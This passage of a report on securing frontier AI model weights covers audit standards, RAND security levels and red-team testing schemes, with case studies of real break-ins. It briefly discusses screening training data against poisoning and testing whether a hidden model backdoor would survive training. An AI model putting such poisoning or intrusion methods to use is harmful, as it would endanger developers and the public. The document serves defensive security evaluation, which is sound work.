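Under the rule alone, SL5 would differ from SL4 only in its defences against military takeover, so almost everything else that SL5 adds must come from the experts' adjustments. Those adjustments may be justified, because the rule ignores how much better states are at attacks that weaker groups can also attempt. For example, reaching a network that has no outside connection scores 2 at OC3 and OC4 but 4 at OC5, so SL5 plausibly needs stronger measures against that attack. But those measures rest on the experts' opinions about the strongest states, where the experts differed most.

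The threshold also has a drawback at lower levels, because a score of 1 can mean up to a 20 per cent chance of success and the rule does not require a defence against such an attack. Ten independent attempts with a 15 per cent chance each would succeed at least once about 80 per cent of the time, so a company that expects many attempts might reasonably adopt measures from a level above the one the rule gives.

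RAND's warning against treating its benchmarks as a compliance regime follows from this method. The benchmarks are meant to inform a security team's decisions, so an auditor who used the SL4 measures as a checklist would be misusing them.

### Lists written for AI

The Foundation for American Innovation examined how much of this work existing standards already cover. It applied SP 800-53, ISO 27001, SOC 2 and several others to a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. Many of their controls still apply there, but the standards are based on assumptions about how a data centre works that don't hold for a training cluster. Conventional defences mainly inspect traffic entering and leaving the building, at a few chosen points. In a training cluster, most traffic passes between the AI chips, at volumes that may make inspection infeasible, and the usual inspection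 points don't exist.

According to the same analysis, there is little agreed vocabulary for events such as the theft of weights or the sabotage of a training run, and data-centre standards rarely require adequate protection against emissions unless the site handles classified information. A company could therefore pass an ordinary audit with no defence against the side-channel attacks described above. The think tank recommends starting from the high-impact controls in SP 800-53 and adding an overlay, a supplement that specifies what the controls leave open and adapts them to a particular setting. Until someone completes one, it says, developers will have no consistent basis for assessing their improvised controls.

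Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, published in July 2026, provides a basis for guidelines of this kind. It covers the computing environment of an AI data centre: access, management, computation and storage. It leaves the building, power and cooling systems, staff and supply chain to a separate project. The threats it describes include attacks on firmware, the low-level software built into each component. An intruder who alters firmware can operate beneath the operating system and remain after the owner reinstalls all the software above the firmware. Small management processors on each server are a particular concern, because administrators use them to control machines remotely and an intruder could do the same.

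The draft suggests defences such as hardware that verifies software before it runs and human approval for critical actions, but these are general recommendations with no pass mark or test procedure. Guo and Tomlinson do argue for building verification into data centres from the start, so that operators can report continuously on whether their controls work. They also conclude that AI data centre security still lacks established standards.

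RAND's SL3 benchmark is more concrete. It calls for dedicated devices for the weights, software interfaces that make copying difficult, a programme against insider threats and several kinds of testing. It also includes SP 800-171 (a NIST standard for protecting sensitive government information held by contractors) or an equivalent, which is straightforward to audit. Other items, such as "effective honeypots" (decoys that reveal an intruder), require the assessor to decide what counts as passing.

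The most ambitious list is the draft SL5 standard, from a non-profit task force with about 100 people on its technical side, including security engineers from frontier developers. The online edition, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), has 43 controls in ten families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk. The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53 and describes a network with no outside connections, where separate enclaves hold the weights. Staff are divided into five sensitivity levels, and only those at the highest may enter the protected rooms without an escort. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

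Meeting all 43 controls would not bring a developer to SL5, and Thiergart and colleagues don't claim that it would. They chose measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips, so that developers could still reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They expect the complete standard to also include most controls from existing high-security baselines. Some of the equipment may not exist yet. For example, they note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory, whereas the draft calls for the AI chip to control this itself.

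The draft explains how assessors can check some requirements but not others. It sets a five-minute limit for responding to alarms in rooms where sensitive material is lying open, which assessors can test by timing a response. It also calls for companies to assess a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, for example by checking that they reject unsigned firmware. Testing a few chips would probably expose a design fault common to all of them. It would be much less effective if a state had tampered with only ten chips in a delivery of 10,000, because a random sample of 100 would have about a 10 per cent chance of including any of them. Even if the sample did include an altered chip, that chip might pass the test.

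The draft lets the company's chief security officer or site security manager certify buildings. It leaves open whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Personnel vetting has a similar weakness, because private companies can't investigate applicants as thoroughly as a government can.

The draft's control on incoming data is an especially clear example of how a company can comply without being protected. Companies must screen all incoming data for material designed to corrupt or manipulate their models. But Thiergart and colleagues say the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries, and they ask companies to fund research into better ones. An assessor could correctly report that a developer screens everything, keeps suspect data apart and has humans review it, even while a capable state's poisoned data gets through.

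### What the record shows

Industries that have required audits for years should provide some evidence of whether audits make organisations harder to breach. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American compliance regimes for RAND, in sectors including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. Where any of these was weak, fewer firms complied and their security measures had more gaps.

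This is useful evidence about how to get companies to adopt controls, but not about whether those controls stop intruders. Even if every firm complied, a regime could fail against states if its requirements were too weak. Mitch and colleagues also compare three possible compliance regimes for AI developers. They rate a government-enforced regime highest for security and expect it to defend against states, though nobody has built one. It is the only one of the three that adds government penetration tests to the usual audits. An industry-led certification scheme would rely on periodic third-party audits, incident reports and vulnerability scans, and they expect it to set weaker requirements to avoid driving companies away.

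Microsoft held a full set of compliance certificates when hackers linked to China read email in Exchange Online, its hosted mail service, in May and June 2023. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents, reported in 2024 that the intruders had reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

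The hackers used a stolen cryptographic key, which Microsoft had created in 2016, to forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. The key was for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it work for business and government mailboxes too. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer keys in 2021, after the manual procedure caused an outage, and it had no automatic warning for old keys that were still active. The State Department discovered the intrusion through logs that it paid extra to receive. Microsoft could not determine how the hackers had obtained the key.

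The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Yet at the time the company had SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certification covering the service, and federal agencies used it under FedRAMP. An audit can check whether keys are replaced on schedule, and SP 800-53 has a control for managing them. So either the scope of the audits excluded the consumer keys, perhaps because those keys belonged to a different product, or the audits covered them but failed either to detect the problem or to get it fixed. The Board's recommendations included allowing FedRAMP to hold special reviews of approved services after serious incidents.

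One breach can't show how often audits help, since nobody knows how many intrusions the same controls prevented. Comparisons between many organisations would be better evidence, and a few exist for weaker attackers. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) compared US hospitals, before and after they attested to meeting a federal standard for electronic health records, with similar hospitals that had not attested. The standard included security requirements. The attesting hospitals suffered fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but did not improve further the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and later fell, and the study found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders.

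These results suggest that working towards a standard can produce a real but limited gain, but they don't transfer easily to frontier developers. The hospitals were attesting to their use of a records system as well as to security, and most hospital attackers are much weaker than a state intelligence service. A similar comparison for state espionage would need a reliable count of successful thefts, which hardly anyone has, as the previous section explained.

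### Working towards the checklist

Critics of compliance often say that companies optimise for the audit. A security team with a fixed budget can spend a month producing evidence for the assessor or closing a route to the weights that no standard mentions, but only the evidence affects the certificate. Without being dishonest, the company can also define the audit's scope narrowly, choose undemanding values for the parameters that SP 800-53 leaves blank, and tidy up its records shortly before the assessor arrives. RAND warns that an overly prescriptive framework can distract an organisation from its own security needs.

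Certificates may also attract untrustworthy companies. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) examined the seals that websites display to reassure visitors. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one, probably because the seal was easy to get and dubious sites had the most to gain from it. A competing scheme with somewhat stricter requirements did better. Website seals are much less rigorous than a FedRAMP assessment, but the comparison suggests that a certificate is informative only if it is hard for insecure companies to get.

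Defenders of audits usually reply that many intrusions begin with a basic flaw that an audit would have caught. In 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States after criminals got in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. A competent assessor with that account in scope would have asked why it didn't require a second proof of identity.

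The reply also applies in part to states, because they do not need their best methods against a company that leaves easier routes open. Ten of the 38 vectors in RAND's table score above 1 even for amateurs, including unpatched software, exposed passwords and forgotten copies of sensitive data. For a standard state operation against a company with only SL1 defences, all ten score at least 3, which means at least a 40 per cent chance of success. A developer that closes these routes forces the state to use a zero-day, recruit an insider or try something else that costs more and risks exposure.

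The two arguments are compatible. A company may well neglect unusual threats because of its audits and still be safer than it would have been without audits. The harm comes mainly when the company has fixed the basics but still measures its progress by the audit. At that point, more compliance work probably does little against states, while the routes that matter most to them, such as a planted employee or a compromised supplier, may get only a cursory check of the paperwork.

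Looser standards would not obviously help. RAND observes that flexible frameworks let organisations reach very different conclusions about what good security requires, which is a problem when a theft would also harm the public. A more promising change would be to keep the existing list of controls but examine more closely how they are designed and operated. An assessor learns more by trying to copy the weights with only one approval than by reading the policy, though an audit that does this starts to resemble a penetration test.

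### What a clean audit establishes

A clean audit shows that an assessor found no serious gap between a standard and the controls in scope. If the audit covered how the controls operated as well as how they were designed, it is also evidence that they generally worked during the audit period. Such an audit can be quite strong evidence that a developer removes old accounts, replaces its keys and reviews who has access.

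A clean audit is much weaker evidence that the developer meets SL4. Suppose a state could breach 80 of 100 systems. Many of the routes it would use aren't on the assessor's list, so 72 of those 80 pass the audit, as do 19 of the 20 that the state could not breach. The state could therefore breach 72 of the 91 systems that pass, or 79 per cent, so a clean audit lowers the estimated chance that a system is breachable by only one percentage point. It could breach eight of the nine that fail, so a failed audit deserves more attention than a clean one. These figures, like those below, are invented for illustration.

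The same kind of audit could be far more informative about security against criminals. If criminals could breach 50 of 100 systems, mostly because basic protections were missing, the assessor might pass only 20 of those 50 but 45 of the other 50. A system that passed would then have a 31 per cent chance of being breachable by criminals, compared with 50 per cent before the audit.

A certificate usually omits the details that determine how close a real audit is to either example. To judge a developer's claim, a reader needs the full report's account of the audit's boundary, the period it covered, the values the company chose for itself, and any exceptions. If the boundary excludes the training cluster, even a perfect result provides almost no evidence about the security of the weights.

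## Red-teaming

An auditor who tries to copy the weights with only one of the required approvals is testing a control that the standard mentions. A red team isn't limited to those controls. It might bypass the approval software by tricking an engineer into running a malicious file, then finding a late checkpoint on a research machine that the audit left out. AI companies also call jailbreak tests "red-teaming", but the teams described here attack the company itself.

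### Penetration tests, red teams and purple teams

The European Central Bank oversees a red-teaming scheme for financial firms. According to its *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a penetration test gives a detailed picture of technical flaws, often in one isolated system, but doesn't assess a targeted attack on a whole organisation, including its people and procedures. For example, a penetration tester might list forty flaws in an AI developer's login servers and rate most of them as minor, while a red team might break in using only two of those flaws and a receptionist it persuaded to help.

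In purple-teaming, the attackers (red) and the defenders (blue) work together. The attackers try a technique, the defenders check whether their monitoring detected it, and both sides adjust and try again. Gekker and colleagues expect this to produce richer findings than either team would get alone, since defenders can adapt as soon as they see a technique work. But because the defenders know an attack is coming, the exercise can't show whether they would have noticed it without warning.

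| | Penetration test | Red team | Purple team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Find flaws in defined systems | Reach a goal by any permitted route | Improve detection and response |
| Do the defenders know? | Usually | No, except for a small group | Yes, they take part |
| Main result | A list of flaws to fix | An account of which routes worked and whether anyone noticed | Better alarms and procedures |

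### An engagement from start to finish

Financial regulators have the most developed rules for red-teaming. In Britain, the Bank of England and its fellow regulators have used a scheme called CBEST since 2014 to test banks, insurers and financial market infrastructure. The EU's scheme, TIBER-EU, dates from 2018 (ECB, 2025). The ECB revised it in January 2025 to fit the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law. DORA requires significant institutions to undergo "threat-led penetration testing", a form of red-teaming, at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

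A frontier developer that hired a red team under similar rules would first choose the goal of the test. Under both schemes, a firm lists its most important functions, the systems behind them, and the "flags" that the attackers should try to capture. A bank's flag might be the ability to alter payments, while a developer's might be a marked file stored beside the weights or the ability to change training code without approval. The regulator has to agree to the list, which makes it harder for a firm to leave out the systems it is worried about.

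The next stage is **threat intelligence**. A specialist company studies who is likely to attack the firm and what attackers could learn from outside, such as leaked passwords, exposed servers and the names of key staff. It then writes scenarios based on how real groups operate. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* allows about ten weeks for this and tells the specialists to concentrate on what is probable rather than everything theoretically possible. That focus is sensible for a bank with a limited budget but less reassuring for a developer worried about states, because evidence about real attacks comes mostly from attacks that somebody noticed.

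The firm and the testers then agree on the **rules of engagement**, which set out what the team may do, which systems it must leave alone, and whom to call if something breaks. Both schemes test live systems, so an accident could interrupt real payments or, for an AI developer, a training run. The firm can halt the test at any time.

Very few people inside the firm know about the test. A small control group runs it, and the Bank of England suggests that this group usually include only one expert for each system under attack. Its members sit at the top of the incident reporting chain, so if the defenders discover the intrusion and want to call the police, the request goes through someone who knows that the intruders are testers. Everyone else, including the security team, should believe that any attack they see is real. The testing companies must tell the regulator if they suspect the firm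 of warning its defenders, narrowing the scope to protect weak systems, or pressing for a more favorable report.

The red team starts the attack by gaining entry, perhaps through a deceptive email, an unpatched server or a supplier's account. TIBER-EU also allows testers to enter a building and plant a device, if the firm consents and the law permits it. The team then moves from the first compromised machine towards its goal, collecting passwords and permissions and using each to reach the next machine. The ECB requires at least 12 weeks of active attack. The Bank of England suggests about 14 weeks for the testing phase, which includes planning and review.

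A team that gets stuck can ask for a "leg-up", such as a login or a connection to the internal network, so that it can still test the defenses behind the barrier that stopped it. If an attack has three stages and each one stops half the teams that reach it, only a quarter of the teams would test the third stage without leg-ups. The testers must record every leg-up, because a team that received an administrator's password has not shown that an outsider could get one.

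The result includes whether the defenders detect the team. If they do, the control group watches their response and looks for a way to continue without revealing the test. As a last resort, the ECB lets the two sides finish a scenario as a purple-team exercise. If the defenders notice nothing, they learn about the test when the control group tells them it is over.

Under TIBER-EU, the attackers then have four weeks to deliver their report, which covers the flags they reached and missed, the routes that worked and those that failed, and any leg-ups they received. The defenders write a matching report on what they saw at each step. The teams replay the attack together and discuss what the attackers could have done with more time. They then hold a purple-team exercise to explore variations.

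Neither scheme has a pass mark, so a firm that claims to have "passed CBEST" misdescribes the test. A tested firm gets a list of weaknesses and must agree a plan to fix them. British regulators monitor that plan for six to 12 months, or longer if necessary. The CBEST project takes nine to 12 months on average before this monitoring begins, although the suggested phases add up to only 34 weeks.

Retesting repairs is the easiest step to skip, but a firm that waits for its next full test may spend three years relying on a repair that never worked. Gekker and colleagues suggest setting repair deadlines by severity, such as two weeks for urgent flaws and four for high-priority ones, then retesting each repair. They also want rules for weaknesses that a team found but could not exploit in time, since a stronger attacker might succeed.

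### What the tests of banks have found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests. The attackers the testers imitated most often included highly capable states, organised criminals and malicious insiders. The regulators counted 469 successful tactics across the tests, or about 36 per firm. A tactic is a step in an attack, such as getting in, stealing a password or moving to another machine.

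The weaknesses that let the testers through were mostly familiar:

- systems that the firm had not patched or had configured inconsistently
- weak passwords, and passwords that staff kept in spreadsheets or shared folders
- accounts with more permissions than their owners needed
- monitoring that missed early signs of an attack or the removal of data
- poor separation between networks, including those for development and live services
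- helpdesks that did little to check who was calling

An attacker could exploit any of these weaknesses without a zero-day. The poor separation between development and live systems seems especially relevant to AI developers, whose researchers often need to work close to the model. The firms also scored themselves above target on gathering and using intelligence about attackers. Although this is a different skill from stopping attackers, the scores are a reminder that a good self-assessment proves little.

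The figure of 469 is hard to interpret on its own. The regulators don't publish how many tactics failed, how many teams captured their flags, or how many of the 13 firms had each weakness. A more skilful or persistent team would also produce a higher count against the same defences. The results are good evidence of what tends to go wrong in large, regulated firms, but nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

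Tests that imitate insiders can find weaknesses that attacks from outside would miss. The web edition of the Bank of England's guide, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, points to the value of imitating insiders with extensive privileges, because defences may be thinner inside the network than at its edge. A developer that has mostly defended against outsiders may learn more from a scenario that starts with a researcher's account.

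### Three American break-ins

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red-team exercises against government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. It has published unusually detailed accounts of some of these exercises without naming the targets.

In 2022, a red team from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attacked a large infrastructure operator with several sites. The team sent tailored emails to seven employees and built a rapport with some of them before inviting them to a fake online meeting. Two responded, which gave the team access to a workstation at each of two sites. It then spread through the network and reached machines adjacent to the operator's most sensitive systems. Multi-factor authentication kept it out of one of these systems, and it ran out of time to complete a workable plan against another. CISA had also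 planned 13 actions to provoke a response from the defenders. Although CISA considered the operator's security mature, the defenders never detected the team, even when it was trying to attract attention.

In 2023, a red team tested a federal agency for about eight months, imitating a state attacker for the first five without telling the agency's defenders. The team entered through a known flaw in an unpatched web server and took over one part of the network, but found no credentials there for the Windows systems, so it got into those separately by phishing. There it found an administrator's unsecured credentials, took control of the whole Windows environment, and moved into a partner organisation that the agency's systems trusted. The defenders noticed none of this during the five months. CISA attributed this partly to poor collection and analysis of logs, and partly to defenders looking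 mainly for signs of known attacks.

In the third case, published in November 2024, another infrastructure operator stopped the team's first phishing attempts. The team then found a web shell, a small program that gives remote control of a server, which an earlier security tester had left behind, and used it to take over the operator's main network and several sensitive systems. The defenders saw evidence of the early activity but did not act on it promptly. The operator's leaders had also played down a weakness that their security staff had identified. A careless test can leave a company less secure than before, which justifies TIBER-EU's requirement that testers plan the removal of their backdoors and other tools.

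CISA presumably published cases that others could learn from, so its teams' success in all three published tests does not mean that they always succeed. The cases are most useful as evidence about detection. The federal agency's defenders noticed nothing for five months, so a lack of alarms before the test is also weak evidence that no one had broken in.

### The Pentagon's tests

The annual report of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation includes the results of cyber red-team tests on military networks and weapons. The report for the 2014 financial year described significant vulnerabilities in nearly every weapons programme the office had tested. By 2018, red teams more often had difficulty getting in or keeping their access, but the office judged that defences were not improving faster than the capabilities of potential attackers.

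The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal bodies for Congress, reviewed tests of weapon systems from 2012 to 2017. It reported in 2018 that testers had routinely found critical weaknesses in systems under development, often with fairly simple tools. In one test, two people got into a weapon system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. In a third case, a retest found that the programme had corrected only one of the 20 weaknesses identified in an earlier assessment.

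The auditors thought the known weaknesses were probably only a fraction of the total, because the Pentagon had not tested every programme and its tests did not cover the full range of threats. Weapon systems are unlike AI data centres, and many of those in the review were still in development, but the review still suggests that an organisation with secrets, money and a strong reason to fear foreign states may not have dealt with basic security.

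There seems to be no comparable public account of a red team attacking a frontier AI developer's own infrastructure. Developers have some reason to keep the details private, because a full report would help the next attacker. But CISA's reports show that testers can describe the route they took, how long they went undetected and what mistakes the defenders made without naming the organisation. Readers might still soon guess which frontier developer had been attacked, because there are so few.

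### How RAND's requirements rise

RAND lists some kind of testing at every security level. Each level keeps the requirements of those below it.

| Level | Main tests that RAND adds |
|---|---|
| SL1 | The company's own security team looks for flaws at least once a year. |
| SL2 | An accredited outside organisation reviews the system and carries out a penetration test before anyone considers it secure. The company also rewards outsiders who report flaws. |
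| SL3 | The security team tests continuously, and testers also try to get into the buildings. An elite outside red team receives substantial funding, the system's design and code, and employee credentials. |
| SL4 | The outside team has a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. Red-teamers also attack the physical site that holds the weights, and specialists keep looking for new attacks on the interfaces to them. |
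| SL5 | A dedicated team of top specialists searches for zero-days and other flaws that could affect the system. |

Red-teaming requirements change most at SL3. At SL2, a company can hire a competent firm and fix the flaws it finds. At SL3, RAND wants a team that knows how advanced attackers work and has a record of finding and exploiting flaws. Such people often come from groups like Microsoft's Security Response Center or Google's Project Zero, which hunts for zero-days. The team gets the code, which saves it months of guesswork and lets it imitate an attacker who has already stolen it. It also gets employee credentials, so it can test what a disloyal employee could do, and can request any other access it needs to test other parts of the system.

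RAND asks the SL3 team to pay special attention to the interface to the weights and its login system. The interface is meant to make the weights hard to copy, but a flaw in it could let someone who is allowed to run the model steal it. Gekker and colleagues recommend that red teams also examine several other targets that conventional testers may overlook, including training data, checkpoints and the servers that run the model for customers. They also suggest testing whether an intruder could use a company's internal AI tools to speed up the attack.

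At SL4, the team needs experience with opponents who plan for years, recruit people, and combine physical and digital methods. RAND also calls for attempts to extract the weights from inside the protected environment, a narrower test than a full red-team operation. A developer may find it difficult to check a "proven track record" against intelligence services, since much of that work is secret. Government references would help, but not every testing company or customer can get them.

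The SL5 requirement to search for zero-days removes flaws that a state might use, whereas a red team shows how an attacker could combine flaws, people and procedures. RAND's list for SL5 does not add a red team as strong as the attackers the level is meant to stop, so a developer could complete every test on the list without facing an attack of OC5 strength. Gekker and colleagues say that commercial teams can generally imitate OC3 operations and some OC4 operations, but none can fully imitate OC5.

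RAND also gives no figures for the size of the team, the length of the test or the budget, so "substantial funding" could mean very different amounts of testing. Ten testers working for TIBER-EU's minimum of 12 weeks would put in 120 person-weeks. An OC4 operation, at RAND's upper limit of 100 people for a year, could put in 5,200, or about 43 times as many. Giving the testers credentials and source code narrows the gap by sparing them some of the work, but nobody has shown by how much.

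Gekker and colleagues want specifications to include the person-years of expert work, the budget and the permitted tactics. They warn that companies can otherwise put too few resources into a test and still claim to have met the requirement. Stricter rules could bring business to Irregular, the testing company where some of them work, but the comparison of person-weeks suggests the concern is real.

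### How the usual restrictions bias the result

Time probably matters most. If a team would need six months on average to find a way into a system, with the same chance of finding it each week, it would succeed in about 37 per cent of 12-week tests (1 − e^(−12/26)). In the other 63 per cent, the developer would hear that the team had failed, even though a state with the same skills and two years to spend would get in about 98 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but in CISA's 2022 infrastructure test the team did have a workable plan that it ran out of time to finish.

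The bias is larger if the team is still making progress on the last day than if it gives up early because it has run out of ideas. Both financial schemes therefore ask testers what else they could have achieved with more time. The answer is an opinion, possibly influenced by a commercial interest in a longer contract, but it is often more useful than knowing only that the testers did not capture a flag.

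**Forbidden targets** leave whole attack routes untested. A contract with a developer doesn't normally permit testers to break into its cloud provider, its chip supplier or its staff's home computers, and doing so without permission could be a crime. CBEST and TIBER-EU tests can include outside suppliers, but only with preparation and the suppliers' involvement. In RAND's table, the experts gave attacks through outside code the top score for both classes of state operation. If the rules exclude those suppliers, a failed attack provides no evidence of whether that route is secure.

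A red team can simulate a compromised supplier by starting with the access that supplier would have. The test shows how much damage an attacker could do with that access, but not how hard the supplier would be to compromise. A developer that confuses the two may spend money on the wrong defenses.

Red teams also can't try bribery or coercion, which are among the most promising methods a state has. The ECB rightly tells firms to forbid testers from bribing, threatening or blackmailing employees, but a state may be willing to do all three. RAND's experts gave bribery and extortion each a 4 for OC3 and OC4 operations, meaning a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success under their assumptions, and a 5 for OC5.

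Red teams usually simulate a recruited insider by using an employee's credentials. If the testers can then copy the weights, the company has a serious problem whether or not any of its staff would take a bribe. If they can't, that account alone is not enough. But a real accomplice could also answer questions, vouch for a visitor or persuade a colleague to approve a request, so the test understates what a cooperative insider could do.

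The need to avoid harming live systems also limits red-teaming. The Bank of England lets testers reach a position from which they could launch a destructive attack, but they stop there. That is usually enough to prove that sabotage was possible. It proves less about subversion of a model, where the attacker has to make a change that survives further training and goes unnoticed for months. A team that gains the power to edit training data has found a serious weakness but has not shown that a hidden backdoor would work. A separate copy of the training system would allow a fuller test, provided it resembled the real one.

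Some differences between a test and a real attack make the defences look worse than they are. Testers don't risk prison or a diplomatic crisis, so they can take chances that a spy would avoid. They may also start with information that a real attacker would have to work for. A successful test can therefore overstate the danger from a cautious attacker, especially if it depended on a risky visit to the office. But for a patient state with many other options, these differences probably offset only a small part of its advantage in time, tools and freedom from the testers' rules.

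Testers' incentives can also matter, because a company chooses and pays its red team and may not hire it again if its report embarrasses management. A team that always uses the same techniques may also miss the same flaws each time. The Bank of England encourages firms to change testing companies between CBEST assessments and says regulators will ask why if they don't. Gekker and colleagues suggest paying teams in a way that rewards thorough searching over doing the minimum the contract requires.

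### What a commercial team's result establishes

If a commercial red team starts with no access and copies the weights within three months, any claim to SL3 or above is in serious doubt. The developer also learns the route the team took and how long the defenders took to notice, if they noticed at all. If the team needed an engineer's login, the developer would need other evidence of how hard it is to get one.

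Success at a lesser goal needs more careful interpretation. A team that reads internal email may have shown that algorithmic insights are exposed without getting close to the weights. If the weights are on a separate network, the developer can fairly say that its most important barrier held. But it should also check whether the email contained passwords, network diagrams or the names of people worth bribing, because a longer operation could have used them to reach the weights.

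If a well-funded red team with broad permissions fails to breach a system, that is reasonable evidence that the system is protected against criminals of similar skill, but much weaker evidence that it is protected against states. Each restriction on the team weakens this evidence further, because it raises the chance that the team missed a real vulnerability.

How the red team failed also matters. If the defenders caught it repeatedly within hours, at several points and without help from anyone who knew about the test, the developer has some evidence that its monitoring works. If nobody noticed the team but it ran out of time two machines away from the weights, the defences did little more than slow it down. In both cases the developer could truthfully announce that an elite red team had failed to steal its model. To tell the two cases apart, a customer or regulator would need to know where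 the testers were on the last day, what was stopping them, and whether anyone had detected them.

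## Giving testers the powers of a state

Commercial red teams fall short of OC5 operations, and Gekker and colleagues point out that there is no shared standard for tests at that level. The experts they consulted ranked writing such a standard as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security.

One way to narrow the gap between testers and a state is assumed access. The developer gives the testers something a state could obtain, such as an employee's login, and the test measures how far they get from there.

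### What a contractor lacks

A rich developer could pay for more testers and longer tests, but money cannot buy some of a state's advantages. A contractor may find one zero-day during a test, whereas a state can start with several and continue its attack if the defenders discover one. A state can also tamper with equipment on its way to the data centre, and its officers rarely face prosecution at home for break-ins abroad.

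For OC5 tests, Gekker and colleagues propose giving testers insider credentials, network access in place of a zero-day, entry to buildings, and full knowledge of the system's design. The table applies the same idea to a state's other advantages.

| What a state has | What the team could receive | What the test then leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A stock of zero-days | Control of a machine that such a flaw would open | Whether the defenders would notice the break-in |
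| Recruited insiders | An employee's account and laptop | How hard it is to recruit someone, and what a willing accomplice could add |
| Tampered supplies | A server with a harmless altered component already installed | Whether checks on delivery would catch the alteration |
| Physical operations | A badge, or a device already connected inside the building | Whether guards and locks would stop an intruder |
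| Years of patience | Design documents and source code | The chance to wait for a rare mistake or for a planted agent's promotion |
| Legal impunity | Written permission from the developer and its suppliers | Bribery, threats and attacks on anyone who has not agreed |

Giving testers a foothold on one machine can make a test harsher or milder than a real attack. The testers skip the initial exploit, which could crash a server or leave traces, so they avoid a risk that a spy would have to take. But a state with a zero-day for the first machine may have another for the second, and a single foothold doesn't reproduce that advantage.

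Giving testers a state's powers mainly helps by letting them spend their time on the defences the developer most needs to know about. Suppose a state would obtain an employee's login in 95 per cent of operations and testers in only 30 per cent, and that either would get from the login to the weights 20 per cent of the time. The state would then succeed in 19 per cent of operations and the testers in 6 per cent. Ten independent tests would have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one success if the testers started outside, and an 89 per cent chance if they started with the login. These figures are invented, but providing the login has this advantage whenever testers are much worse than the state at obtaining it.

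### A claim about one compromised account

Suppose a developer claims that its weights stay safe if an attacker compromises any one employee's account. To make the claim testable, the developer must specify the attacker, a time limit and what "safe" means. A better version is that ten experienced testers, given one employee's account, cannot copy the weights out of the company's network within six months.

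The team receives the employee's laptop, password and second login factor, along with network diagrams and the source code of the software that guards the weights. It doesn't receive an administrator's password, a second person's approval or entry to the data centre.

The choice of employee matters because the claim covers every employee. If 10 of 2,000 accounts have a forgotten permission that leads to the weights, a random selection of 20 accounts has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one. The developer should therefore show the team who has access to what and let it choose the employees. The team might pick a researcher who handles checkpoints, or a helpdesk worker who can reset other people's passwords.

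The two sides also have to agree on whether a second account counts if the team uses the first to trick another employee. A sensible rule is to count any account the team wins for itself towards success, but not any further account the developer hands over. The developer could object that the claim still stands because the attacker now has two accounts, but a real intruder would certainly try to trick other employees, and a claim that excludes this is not very reassuring.

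The developer can avoid moving the real weights by putting a dummy file of the same size in the same storage, behind the same protections. The team succeeds if it copies the whole file to a machine outside the company. A small marker file would be a poor substitute because some defences rely on terabytes of data being slow and conspicuous to move.

The test could end in several ways:

- **The team gets the whole file out.** The claim is false. The developer can't dismiss the result because the team started with a login, since RAND's experts gave state operations more than an 80 per cent chance of success at social engineering, at least against a company with basic defences.
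- **The team reaches the file but can't get it out.** The claim about theft survives. If the team could also alter the file, however, the developer has a serious problem with tampering.
- **The defenders notice and lock the account.** The claim survives, but it depends on the alarms and the people who answer them. The few staff who know about the test can restore the account, record this as a new grant, and find out what would have happened if nobody had been watching.
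- **The team makes no progress.** This is evidence that the accounts it tried are not enough for attackers of similar skill. It isn't evidence about two employees working together, or about an attacker who starts with a tampered server.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, the 2018 review of Pentagon weapon tests, describes a test of a weapon system that restricted what users could do according to their role but did not encrypt its internal communications. An ordinary user could therefore read an administrator's username and password and log in with them. An auditor who checked only the rules for each role might well have approved the system.

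### What a specification would fix

Without written rules, a developer could give three testers a junior employee's login for two weeks and call it an OC5 test. Gekker and colleagues want a specification to set the team's starting access, person-years of work, budget and permitted tactics, which could include malware, social engineering, attempts to enter buildings, and real or simulated human intelligence operations. It would also set out when the team should work without the security staff's knowledge.

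These requirements would vary with the attacker, so a test of defences against criminals could cost much less than one against a top-priority state operation. Gekker and colleagues do not specify the numbers, and warn that some organisations will reject rules that are too rigid.

European financial law already sets numbers like these. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) turns the TIBER-EU method into binding rules. It normally requires an external red team to have a manager with at least five years' relevant experience, two more testers with at least two years each, and five references from earlier work.

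Three people working for the minimum of 12 weeks would put in about 0.7 person-years of work. An OC5 operation at RAND's upper limit would put in 1,000 person-years every year. The regulation sets minimums for the testers' experience and the length of the attack, but not for the total amount of work, which probably matters most when comparing the testers with a state.

Gekker and colleagues suggest repair deadlines of two to four weeks, much shorter than anything the financial rules require. Under those rules, the defenders have up to ten weeks after the attack ends to submit their report, the regulator then checks the paperwork, and the firm has another eight weeks to produce a repair plan. So a firm could take more than 18 weeks to submit the plan, let alone carry it out.

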